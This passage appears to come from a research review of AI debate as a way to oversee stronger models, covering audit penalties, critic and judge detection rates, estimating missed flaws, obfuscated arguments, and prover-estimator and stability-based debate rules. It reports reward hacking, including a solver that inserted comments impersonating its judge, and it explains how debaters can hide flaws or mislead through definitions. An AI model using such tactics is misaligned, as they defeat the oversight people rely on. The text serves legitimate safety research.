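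This gives trainers a reason to introduce penalties early, while the debater's arguments are still simple. The protection is limited, though, because multiplying the penalty by ten only raises the depth a lie needs from eight levels to twelve. A language model that can already write long arguments may be able to produce a lie that deep when debate training starts.

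## How often AI judges and opponents catch wrong answers

Researchers have started to measure how often AI models catch each other's mistakes. The rates range from under 3 percent to nearly 99 percent, partly because researchers count different things as a catch.

In most debate experiments, the judge only has to reject a wrong answer, which it can do without knowing where the mistake is. An auditor who must show which step is wrong has a harder job. *FaithSieve* (2026), a paper on checking mathematical proofs, scores the two abilities separately. "Binary accuracy" measures whether a checker correctly calls a proof valid or invalid, while "exact accuracy" also requires it to name the first wrong step of an invalid proof.

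Neither score means much without the false alarm rate, e. A critic that rejects every answer, correct or wrong, has a detection probability, d, of 1, but its e is also 1. Deterrence depends on the difference between d and e, which in this case is zero.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that a strict prompt reduced missed errors almost to zero for most models, but that result alone doesn't show whether the models found the errors or just declared most proofs incorrect. Using twelve other prompts, one model detected all but 3 of 140 errors with at least one of them. However, an auditor who acted on every prompt's objections would also act on every prompt's false alarms.

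### Training a model against a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a team at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play two roles, solver and critic. The solver answered a competition mathematics problem, and the critic then argued against the answer. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes for its answer, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. For comparison, the team trained one solver with the same judge but no critic, and another directly on the correct answers.

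Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell as the solver learned to fool the judge. One of its tricks was to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic, and these appeared in almost every answer by 60 percent of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The higher peak is a small improvement. The sustained accuracy matters more, because trainers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

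The critic's behavior is less encouraging for audits. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. Later it rarely conceded, because its reward depended on votes against the solver. In some objections, it identified steps that the solver had skipped, but others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

In early runs with no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. The team therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, though the critic could still reason privately at any length. This kept the critic from overwhelming the judge, but may also have made it unable to explain subtle mistakes, which are the most important ones to catch in an audit.

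Finding a mistake and convincing a judge of it also turned out to be different skills. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when the team trained it to do so using the true answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The share of wrong answers a judge rejects can therefore understate how many the critic has recognized.

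*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), which used a similar design with a different model and easier problems. Their critic learned to win with harsh, spurious objections, so the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solver's accuracy still rose. This is possible because training responds to differences in reward, so it still favors correct solutions if they win somewhat more often than wrong ones. Mistaken rejections would be a bigger problem with a severe penalty, since an honest solver would incur it every time the judge rejected a correct solution.

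### When a critic helps a weak judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a critic could agree or disagree with a solver's program or puzzle solution before a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In the baseline, only the solver argued.

Debate helped in three of the five model pairs tested. In those three, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the share of correct answers it rejected stayed about the same. Deterrence needs this combination, in which d rises and e does not. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them.

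In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems to their earlier work and concluded in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helps only when the judge is above some threshold of ability. Their figures suggest that some of the benefit depends on what debate is compared with. On mathematics, the judge gpt-oss-20B scored 0.746 (where 1 is perfect) with debate and 0.682 when only the solver argued. But it scored 0.750 when it saw the solution with no further argument, so for this judge debate may only have done less harm than one-sided advocacy.

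Judges also relied heavily on the critic. One judge's recall, roughly the share of answers it classified correctly, was 88 percent when the critic was right and 47 percent when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's verdict without checking it. Such a judge would be of little use against an obfuscated argument, because the honest debater has no specific flaw to report and the judge would not look for one itself.

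Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested whether longer debates are harder to cheat. For each of 28 questions, it sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, or about 52,500 model calls per question. It then imitated training by selecting the solutions that a weaker judge scored highest. On programming questions, selecting for the judge's approval alone raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critique removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On formal proofs, however, rebuttals lowered accuracy.

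Selecting the most persuasive critiques made no measurable difference, so the experiment gives no evidence that training the critic would help catch more errors. The group had turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. A critic would often list several false flaws before a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust it. The longest of these debates had only three turns, whereas an obfuscated argument with 20 levels takes about 20 rounds.

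### Errors that judges learn to accept

Training can greatly reduce the share of wrong answers that a judge catches. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained small models on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded each model for answers that it judged correct itself. Zhou also checked the answers against the true ones, but did not use the results in training or show them to the judge.

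The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the models from reasoning before they answered. When the models could reason, they were right much more often, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and their accuracy was only around 10 percentage points.

Zhou then showed the same answers to other judges. The table, calculated from Zhou's results, gives the percentage of wrong answers and the percentage of correct answers that each judge rejected before and after the training. The last column is d − e after training, in percentage points.

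| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d − e after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the trained model's own judge) | 34.9 → 9.4 | 3.6 → 3.5 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.6 → 8.2 | 2.9 → 3.1 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 → 43.2 | 25.0 → 35.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.1 → 23.4 | 5.4 → 6.9 | 16.5 |
| Strict panel of the first three | 56.2 → 44.8 | 25.1 → 36.2 | 8.6 |

The strict panel passed an answer only if all three judges accepted it, yet it passed 55 percent of the wrong answers. It was much stricter than Qwen3-4B alone, but most of the added strictness was indiscriminate, since the panel also rejected more than a third of the correct answers. If trainers used Qwen3-4B to audit every answer, the smallest penalty that works as a deterrent would rise during training from about 3 times the gain to 17 times.

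Zhou found that one change worked, making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. Qwen3-4B then accepted 1.2 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 72 percent when merely prompted to recompute the solution. With this change, the audit checks the conclusion, so the judge must be able to solve the problem. Qwen3-4B could solve 93 percent of these problems. On harder programming problems, a smaller judge became easier to fool when it committed to an answer first, because most of its own solutions were wrong. An auditor may have the same problem on the questions that debate is meant for.

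### Finding the exact mistake

Locating a mistake is harder than rejecting an answer, especially in a long piece of work. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected records of AI agents working on software, computer and scientific tasks, and tested whether six leading models could find the first mistake in each run. Human annotators had marked these mistakes, and some runs were 200 steps long. The best score was 26.8 percent on software tasks and 32.3 percent on computer tasks, and accuracy was lower on longer runs.

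Naming the first mistake is a stricter test than naming any mistake, and the annotators sometimes disagreed. The low scores may also reflect a lack of training on the task. Rahman and colleagues trained a much smaller model on the annotations, and it located mistakes better than all six. It also worked on scientific tasks, which its training had not included.

In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models' accuracy at identifying the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest quarter of agent runs, while their accuracy at labeling individual steps fell by 4 to 13 points.

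The amount of material an auditor handles at once can matter even more. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro searched 60 documents for planted errors. It found 50 percent of them when it read one document at a time and 2.8 percent when it read large batches. It also reported errors that were not in any of the documents, including a "telepathic squirrel." Trainers could prevent penalties for such inventions by having a program check that the quoted passage exists, but this check would not show whether the passage is wrong.

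Errors in research papers are also hard to find. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used two models to create 713 test cases, each a machine-learning paper with one inserted error that undermined a main claim. GPT 5, the best of the five models tested, found the error with its first guess in 9 percent of the cases and within ten guesses in 39 percent. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best AI reviewer mentioned 27 percent of the errors planted in 115 papers. Its working log contained some of the other errors, so it had found them but not reported them.

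Models do much better on competition proofs. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), human annotators spent more than 500 hours labeling the steps of proofs that leading models wrote for difficult problems. A specialized checker that scored 78.3 on an older test scored only 37.3 on these proofs. A few months later, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) caught about 90 percent of the wrong steps by running GPT-5.4 mini eight times and keeping every objection. Each extra run can catch more errors but also add false alarms.

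Barkallah and colleagues also split proofs into self-contained modules and checked each one on the assumption that the modules it relied on were correct. This was no better than reading the whole proof at finding errors in the competition proofs, but it was clearly better on longer research papers. Each check stays short however long the proof is, but the number of checks grows with the proof, so the method would not solve the problem for an auditor who faces a million end claims.

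Stronger models have appeared since most of these tests and would probably score higher. But debaters would also be stronger, and deterrence depends on how well an auditor finds flaws that a debater of similar ability has hidden.

### Estimating what audits miss

Trainers can't count the flaws that every audit misses, so they would have to estimate the detection probability, d. The available methods all tend to overestimate it when debaters choose flaws that are hard to find.

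The simplest way to estimate d, the probability that an audit detects a flaw, is to plant flaws. If trainers insert 200 flaws into sound arguments and audits find 80, then d is about 40 percent for flaws of that kind. The debater's own flaws may be much better hidden.

The way Xi and colleagues built their test shows how much selection can matter. They had GPT 5 search for 1,358 of the errors it had planted, and it found 53 percent. The final test used only errors that it had missed in that search, and GPT 5 found 31 percent of its own, even with ten guesses per paper. The rates are not strictly comparable, because the first search used the papers' source files and a stricter scoring rule. Still, Xi and colleagues filtered their errors only once, whereas training repeatedly selects for flaws that survive the audits.

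Another method, capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Two auditors independently examine the same debates. Suppose the first finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The first auditor found 24 of the second's 30 flaws, or 80 percent. If the first auditor's 40 flaws are also 80 percent of the total, there are 50 flaws. Together the auditors found 46 different flaws, so they seem to have missed only four.

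If there were another 950 flaws that neither auditor could find, the auditors' lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 50. But the true total would be 1,000, and the first auditor's d would be 4 percent instead of 80 percent.

Zhou's results imply a similar error with real judges. Out of every 1,000 wrong answers after training, Llama rejected 432 and Qwen3-4B rejected 94. The panel that included both rejected 448, only 16 more than Llama alone, so Llama had rejected at least 78 of Qwen's 94. Capture–recapture would put Llama's detection rate at 83 percent or higher, but the actual rate was 43 percent.

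Adding auditors won't catch more flaws if they all miss the same ones. *OSReward* (2026) found that models judging computer-use agents made mistakes on the same hard cases, and a majority vote of the top three was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone.

An auditor might be most likely to miss the same errors as the debater when the two are copies of the same model. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), one model scored 0.617 at telling its own wrong programs from correct ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.894 on wrong programs by a much smaller model. The two scores come from different sets of programs, so the gap does not prove that models are especially bad at spotting their own errors.

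Checking audits against withheld answers, as Zhou did, is the most informative method because it tests flaws that the trained model produces. If audits pass 91 of 100 arguments whose conclusions the trainers know to be false, d is 9 percent for those arguments. This estimate can also be too high. Questions with known answers are often easier to audit than open ones, and a debater that recognizes them can use its best-hidden flaws only on the others. An auditor might also reject the conclusion by solving the question rather than by finding the flaw. This would count as a catch, even though the same auditor could not find the flaw on a question too hard to solve.

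Measuring very small values of d also requires large samples. If 3,000 audits of arguments known to be flawed find nothing, trainers can be about 95 percent confident that d is below 1 in 1,000. They still can't tell whether d is 1 in 10,000 or zero, and the penalty they need depends on which it is.

### No measurement for obfuscated arguments

No published experiment appears to have measured d for deliberately obfuscated arguments between strong models. The 2020 physics debates were between people, and most later work on the problem is theoretical. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for example, calls obfuscated arguments a major obstacle to designing debate rules that provably lead to correct verdicts.

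The existing measurements are a poor substitute for measuring how often an opponent catches a deliberately hidden flaw. The errors they tested were accidents, mistakes that a model planted on request, or answers that training had made convincing to a judge. None of these experiments rewarded a model for building an argument whose false step its opponent could not find.

If the measured rates carried over, audits would look practical. With d at 27 percent, no false alarms and an audit of one debate in a hundred, a penalty of about 370 times the gain would be enough. At the same audit rate, the penalty would have to be more than a million times the gain if d were 1 in 10,500, as it is for 100 random checks of a 20-level obfuscated argument.

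Researchers could measure d directly for one artificial case. They could choose two large primes, multiply them, and show the debaters and the auditor only the product. The dishonest debater would split the range up to the product's square root into a million intervals and claim, for each one, that it contains no prime factor. The researchers would know which claim was false, so they could score an auditor's search without factoring the product. They would have no such answer key for arguments about physics or research strategy.

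## Debate rules that do not depend on finding the flaw

An audit of an obfuscated argument usually fails because the argument needs only one false step, and 100 random checks among a million steps would almost always miss it. But the trainers can write debate rules that reject any argument that depends on every step being right. A false conclusion would then have to rest on many false steps. If 5 percent of the steps are wrong, an auditor who checks 100 at random will find at least one wrong step 99.4 percent of the time, however long the argument is.

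### Conclusions that survive a few mistakes

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives an example from social science. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. A debater says that 66 of the 99 papers qualify. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the debater is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random exposes the lie at least a quarter of the time, and checking ten exposes it about 95 percent of the time. If the debater had said that 50 of the 99 papers qualify, one wrong paper could reverse the result, and the auditor might have to read all 50.

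Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, apply this idea to any calculation that draws on many human judgments. They call a calculation robust if its result stays the same when a small share of the judgments change. A checker can verify a robust calculation without an honest opponent by sampling the judgments and using known methods to check the mechanical parts. Chen and colleagues argue that trainers should want robustness anyway, because people make mistakes and a result that one mistake could reverse doesn't mean much. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing a question or asking several people. When a result depends on every judgment being right, the checker generally has to check them all.

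Sampling also requires the debater to fix its answers in advance, since otherwise it could adjust each answer to fit the questions so far. Guan and colleagues meet this requirement by restoring the model to a saved state before each question, so that it has no memory of the others. They tested the method on robust calculations that consulted an image classifier up to 67 million times, and the checker needed a median of about 76 consultations. The method saved computing time only when the calculation used more than about seven million consultations.

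### Encoding a proof so that errors spread

A mathematical proof is usually not robust, because one bad step can ruin it. In the 1990s, computer scientists found a way to rewrite formal proofs as probabilistically checkable proofs, for which random checks work anyway. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), a checker can learn something useful about such a proof by reading only three randomly chosen bits of it.

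The method relies on redundancy. For example, to send two numbers, a prover can send the heights of a straight line at 1,000 points, with the first two heights equal to those numbers. Two different lines cross at most once, so changing either number changes at least 999 of the 1,000 heights. Real constructions use more complicated polynomials and also test that the values come from such a polynomial and that the encoded proof obeys the rules of logic.

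If the statement is false, any text the prover writes fails a fixed share of the tests, so the auditor can bring the detection probability, d, arbitrarily close to one by repeating them. The auditor never learns which step of the original proof was bad, but the trainers can apply the penalty when a test fails.

But the prover has to do much more work. It must have a complete formal proof, encode all of it, and commit to the encoding before the auditor chooses the tests. A debater who states 80 claims from a tree of a trillion has no such proof to encode, and neither does an honest physicist who relies on experience. The method also needs an exact mathematical rule for whether each step is valid. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem is false for calculations that can consult a "black box" such as human judgment, which gives answers without the steps that led to them.

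### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate allows steps that need human judgment. One debater writes out the entire argument, down to steps small enough for a person to judge. The opponent reads it all and points to a wrong step, and the judge rules on that step alone. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is. In the main example, a model drafts a long contract in which a misplaced comma could cost millions, and a person reads only a small, fixed number of sentences.

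The opponent can find any flaw because it can examine every step, provided it can predict what a person would say about each one. The name "doubly-efficient debate" refers to the work required of both the judge and the honest debater. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, while doing work that grows only slightly faster than T.

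This rule would stop the obfuscated argument about RSA-2048. To argue in full that the number is prime, the dishonest debater would have to rule out about 10^308 possible factors, up to the number's square root. The honest debater can write out the quick test showing that the number is composite.

But the rule also excludes honest arguments that are too long to write out. In their 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a significant sacrifice. A model that had written a large program, for example, would need to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism.

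### Proofs that a computer checks

When every step follows formal rules, a computer can also judge. Proof assistants such as Lean check each step of a proof, so the probability of catching an invalid step is effectively one, apart from bugs in the software. Lean rejected Irving's "incomplete understandings" of earlier versions of the 2025 paper's proof, according to the paper's acknowledgments.

A debater could still mislead a judge about what the proof proves. For example, it could define a "prime" number as one with no factor between 2 and 1,000, then give a flawless machine-checked proof that RSA-2048 is prime. An auditor could catch this by reading the one-line definition, but would have to know to look there. Even when a proof has been machine-checked, it therefore remains open whether the formal statement matches the claim in ordinary language.

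That can be hard to judge when the statement depends on a large body of theory. Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) describes such a case in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. Nobody needs to search the proof for an invalid step, but someone who understands the subject has to judge whether its definitions describe the theory physicists have in mind.

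The theorem covers only half of a Millennium Prize problem, the existence of the theory. The other half, the "mass gap", concerns whether the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, and it was still open in late November. A debater who cited the proof as a solution to the whole problem would be wrong, even though every step of the proof is valid.

Audits are well suited to catching this kind of dishonesty because a statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof. Trainers could have experts read the statements in a small share of debates and penalize misleading ones. However, many important questions, including most about physics experiments or research strategy, have no agreed formal statement to check.

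### Betting against an estimator

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate for arguments that are too long to write out and that depend on human judgment. Under the older rules, an honest opponent had to point to the false subclaim. Under the new ones, the opponent (the estimator) only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The other debater (the prover) earns most of its possible reward by showing in which direction those estimates are wrong. The debate proceeds as follows:

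1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is right. The prover receives a small opening reward, on average in proportion to that probability.
2. The prover says whether the estimate for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into m subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim in turn, which can depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
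4. A computer randomly marks each subclaim true or false using those probabilities. It then applies a rule agreed in advance, such as "the claim is true if most of its subclaims are", to get an outcome of 1 for true or 0 for false.
5. If the prover said "too low", it gains the outcome minus the estimate, multiplied by the stake for that round. If it said "too high", it gains the estimate minus the outcome, multiplied by the same stake. It gains nothing for "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.
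6. The prover picks one subclaim to be the current claim in the next round, where the stake is higher.
7. After the last split, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this verdict replaces the computer's random outcome.

The prover bets in each round before the last that the estimator's new probabilities contradict its previous one, and in the last round that the estimator disagrees with the judge.

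### One false claim that nobody can locate

Suppose a dishonest prover says that RSA-2048 is prime. The estimator runs a quick primality test and gives this answer a probability of zero, so the prover gets no opening reward. The prover then divides the possible factors into m = 10 ranges and claims that each contains no prime factor. One claim is false, but neither side knows which.

The estimator can assign each claim a 90 percent chance of being true. If these chances were independent, all ten claims would be true 35 percent of the time, which would contradict the estimate of zero for the main claim. The estimator avoids this by making each probability depend on the earlier claims, so that together the probabilities describe exactly one false claim in an unknown place. For example, if the first nine claims are true, the tenth has no chance of being true.

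The prover now has to choose a claim and bet on it. The claim is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by 1/m, or 10 percentage points. If the prover says "too low", then before multiplying by the stake, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so its average gain is zero. Saying "too high" reverses the gains and losses, so the average is still zero.

Splitting the claim again doesn't help the prover. The chosen range has a 10 percent chance of containing the factor, so each of its ten parts has a 1 percent chance. The estimate for a part that contains no factor is off by 1/m², or one percentage point. The prover still can't tell which part to bet against, so its average gain is zero at any stake. The honest side avoids losing even though no one has found the flaw.

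The estimator is safe only if the prover also doesn't know where the flaw is. A prover that knew could choose a range with no factor in it and gain 0.1 every time. A reader asked about this case in response to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that summarizes the protocol. Irving replied that the two debaters should be the same model or similar ones, and that the estimator could be allowed to see the prover's reasoning or context. If the prover were a stronger model, the protection could fail. The defense against a debater that deliberately plants a flaw and remembers where it is would therefore need to differ from the defense against one that doesn't know which step of its argument is false.

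### Why an honest prover needs a stable argument

An honest prover must also be able to win when the estimator lies. Suppose the prover's claim is true, but the estimator gives it a probability of only 60 percent. If the estimator tells the truth about the subclaims, its probabilities contradict each other and the prover wins the bet. The estimator can avoid the contradiction by lying slightly about the subclaims too, and then about their subclaims.

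The stakes are meant to make this strategy unprofitable. Let ρ be the largest factor by which errors about subclaims can grow into an error about the main claim. If ρ is 4, an error of 40 percentage points about the main claim requires an error of at least 10 points about some subclaim. The stake also becomes four times as large, so the prover gains as much by betting on that subclaim as it would have by exposing the original lie.

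Suppose there is one split before the judge rules, and the opening, first and last stakes are 0.25, 1 and 4. The table gives the prover's average total reward.

| Prover's argument | Estimator | Prover's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, with ρ = 4 | Honest | 0.25 |
| Honest, with ρ = 4 | Says 60% for the true claim | 0.55 |
| Obfuscated | Honest | 0 |
| Honest, but all 100 subclaims must be true | Says 0% for the true claim | 0.04 |

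If the estimator lies about the first argument, it reduces the opening reward from 0.25 to 0.15 but loses 0.4 later, so it would do better to be honest.

The last row shows why the rules reject some sound arguments. If a claim depends on all 100 subclaims, the estimator can say that exactly one of them is wrong, so the claim is certainly false and each subclaim has a 99 percent chance of being true. An honest estimator would give the same probabilities for an obfuscated argument of this size. The honest prover knows that every subclaim is true, but can expose an error of only one percentage point. At a stake of 4, it earns 0.04 instead of the 0.25 it deserves. Each further split of this kind multiplies what it can earn by 4/100.

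Trainers could make the stake 100 times as large in each round so that the estimator would not gain by lying about the fragile argument. But after five splits, the opening reward would be a trillionth of the last stake, so whether the prover earned it would hardly affect training.

Stable arguments are those with a low enough ρ. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the original definition. An argument is now ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the estimate of each subclaim's overall probability change the main claim's probability by at most ρ × ε, even if the errors are correlated. By this definition, the claim supported by 66 of 99 papers has a ρ of about 4. A claim that requires all m of its subclaims has a ρ of m.

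The original definition instead used the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones, and required the error to shrink as it passed up to the main claim. That doesn't cover an estimator that assigns a 5 percent chance to all the subclaims being false together. Each subclaim's overall probability is then off by only five points, but the main claim's is off by five points too, so the error hasn't shrunk. The corrected definition covers this case and allows errors to grow, but the stakes must then be higher.

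### What the theorems guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. In both, the last stake is 1 and the argument has n levels of splitting, so the largest possible opening reward is 1/ρ^(n+1).

- **Completeness:** if an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, it earns at least 1/ρ^(n+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness:** for any prover, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to 1/ρ^(n+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small error η.

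If η is small enough, a prover that answers 70 percent of questions correctly earns only about 70 percent as much reward as one that is always right. Soundness doesn't require the dishonest argument to be stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If honest arguments are unstable, the prover's reward will be low, but lying still won't increase it.

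Soundness holds only on average over many questions, so the prover may still get away with lying on some of them. In the proof, the estimator responds to a fixed prover, so it would have to adapt again if the prover changed. The paper therefore recommends updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

The estimator's effort is "comparable" to the prover's only in the sense used in complexity theory, where large constant factors don't count. The upper bound on the estimator's size grows in proportion to 1/η² and exponentially with m. It includes a factor of at least 2^(2m), which is about a million for 10 subclaims and about a trillion for 20. η must also be smaller than the tiny reward for honesty. A language model might find good probabilities with much less computation than the bound allows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

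It also doesn't provide a way to train the estimator. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists by starting with one that assigns equal probability to every combination of answers, then correcting it whenever the prover could distinguish its probabilities from the truth. Each correction requires the true answers, which would take exponential computation to find, so training would have to find the estimator some other way.

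### Choosing a subclaim at random

The debate rules in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* use the same idea of stability but don't need an estimator. The first debater splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent calculates ρ, the conclusion's sensitivity to mistakes in those answers. If ρ is above a fixed limit, the first debater loses immediately. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues from there until the judge can decide.

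If the main claim is false, this method chooses a false answer at least 1/ρ of the time at each level, even if the opponent doesn't know which answers are false. After n levels, it catches the lie with a probability of at least 1/ρ^n, which is 1 in 1,024 when ρ = 4 and n = 5. If each claim instead depended on all 99 of its subclaims, a random search might catch the lie only one time in 9.5 billion.

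Every debate ends with a check by the judge, so a penalty of 1,024 times the gain from lying would be enough to deter lying, even though the detection probability is only 1 in 1,024. If the judge is reliable, an honest debater who answers correctly and uses only stable arguments always wins, so the penalty wouldn't fall on them. This guarantee holds for each question separately, unlike the soundness result for prover-estimator debate. Honesty is also the best strategy for each side whatever the other does.

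The guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one debate still depends on the number of levels. With a ρ of 4 at each of 20 levels, it is about one in a trillion. The paper proves that no debate rules can do substantially better if they treat human judgment as a black box and the best available argument has this ρ at every level. Under those conditions, reliably finding a false answer takes on the order of ρ^n human judgments. Better rules would need additional knowledge of how people make judgments or of which claims a debater would find difficult.

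### Disagreement about stable arguments

The usefulness of both protocols depends on how often true answers have stable arguments. Barnes, who together with Christiano described the original problem, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the formal work was impressive. But she didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and she found the paper's title, which promises to avoid obfuscation, a bit misleading. Irving agreed with her comment.

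She objects that the hard part of the original problem was distinguishing obfuscated arguments from honest ones that look similar, not rejecting every suspicious argument. She doesn't think the protocol solves the examples in the 2020 post. She also noted that the original definition of the stability condition excludes arguments in which every step must be correct. The corrected definition doesn't formally exclude them, but their high ρ leaves them with little or no usable reward.

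Barnes still saw some hope, because obfuscated arguments might be hard to build for most claims, or most things a model knows might have a short, stable justification. She thought the honest debaters in the 2020 physics experiments might have done better by offering more independent lines of evidence. She also suggested looking for rules that test whether a debater would know which branch contained a flaw if there were one. For example, someone who understands a short proof about primes can often spot a wrong step, but nobody can tell which range contains a factor of RSA-2048.

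The first version of the paper described a way to make arguments more stable. For each human judgment, the prover would gather many independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. If there are 11 pieces and each is wrong 10 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about one time in 3,400.

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post by a 14-year-old independent student, examines what happens if the evidence isn't independent. Suppose all 11 pieces rest on the same assumption, which is wrong 10 percent of the time. Each piece is as reliable as before, so checking them one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, but the majority is now also wrong 10 percent of the time. Adding a thousand more pieces based on the same assumption wouldn't help. Even if the correlation between errors is only 1 percent, any number of pieces is worth at most about 100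 independent ones, measured by the variance of their average.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already warned that the protocol can't check independence and that trainers would have to establish it another way. The student's objection doesn't affect the main theorems, but it matters for safety if trainers use voting to make arguments stable, because the vote could give a false claim a seemingly stable argument. The post suggests measuring correlations across many past debates, though a dishonest debater could build up a clean record first.

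Nobody knows how common stable arguments are in practice. Irving commented that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation. Barnes wanted studies with well-trained judges who engage deeply with the arguments, and wanted to know whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, not just whether it beats a baseline.

### An attempt to train the debaters

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover and the estimator in debates about long reading passages. Both roles started from the same one-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained the estimator after every batch to give more accurate probabilities, and every fifth batch they rewarded the prover for finding mistakes in those probabilities and for reaching correct answers. Stronger models judged the debates.

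Neither role learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the quality of its probabilities varied widely without clearly improving. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved much like the original model. In a sample debate from a three-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent throughout. A model with eight billion parameters did no better after 120 rounds of training over four days.

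Guan and Hou conclude that the debaters settled into degenerate strategies, either exploiting weaknesses in the estimator or producing uninformative debates. They blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn in training. The results are better evidence that these small models couldn't do the task. A prover that barely changes during training hasn't learned to exploit much. The theory also assumes that an honest prover can already split claims sensibly and answer the resulting subclaims.

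Guan and Hou say their results don't refute the theory. The debates were shallow, and the experiment included no deliberately hidden flaws. Brown-Cohen and Irving had cautioned that following the protocol exactly might be too restrictive for practical training. Guan and Hou recommend training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, then training both roles together, and only then testing them on deep arguments with hidden flaws.
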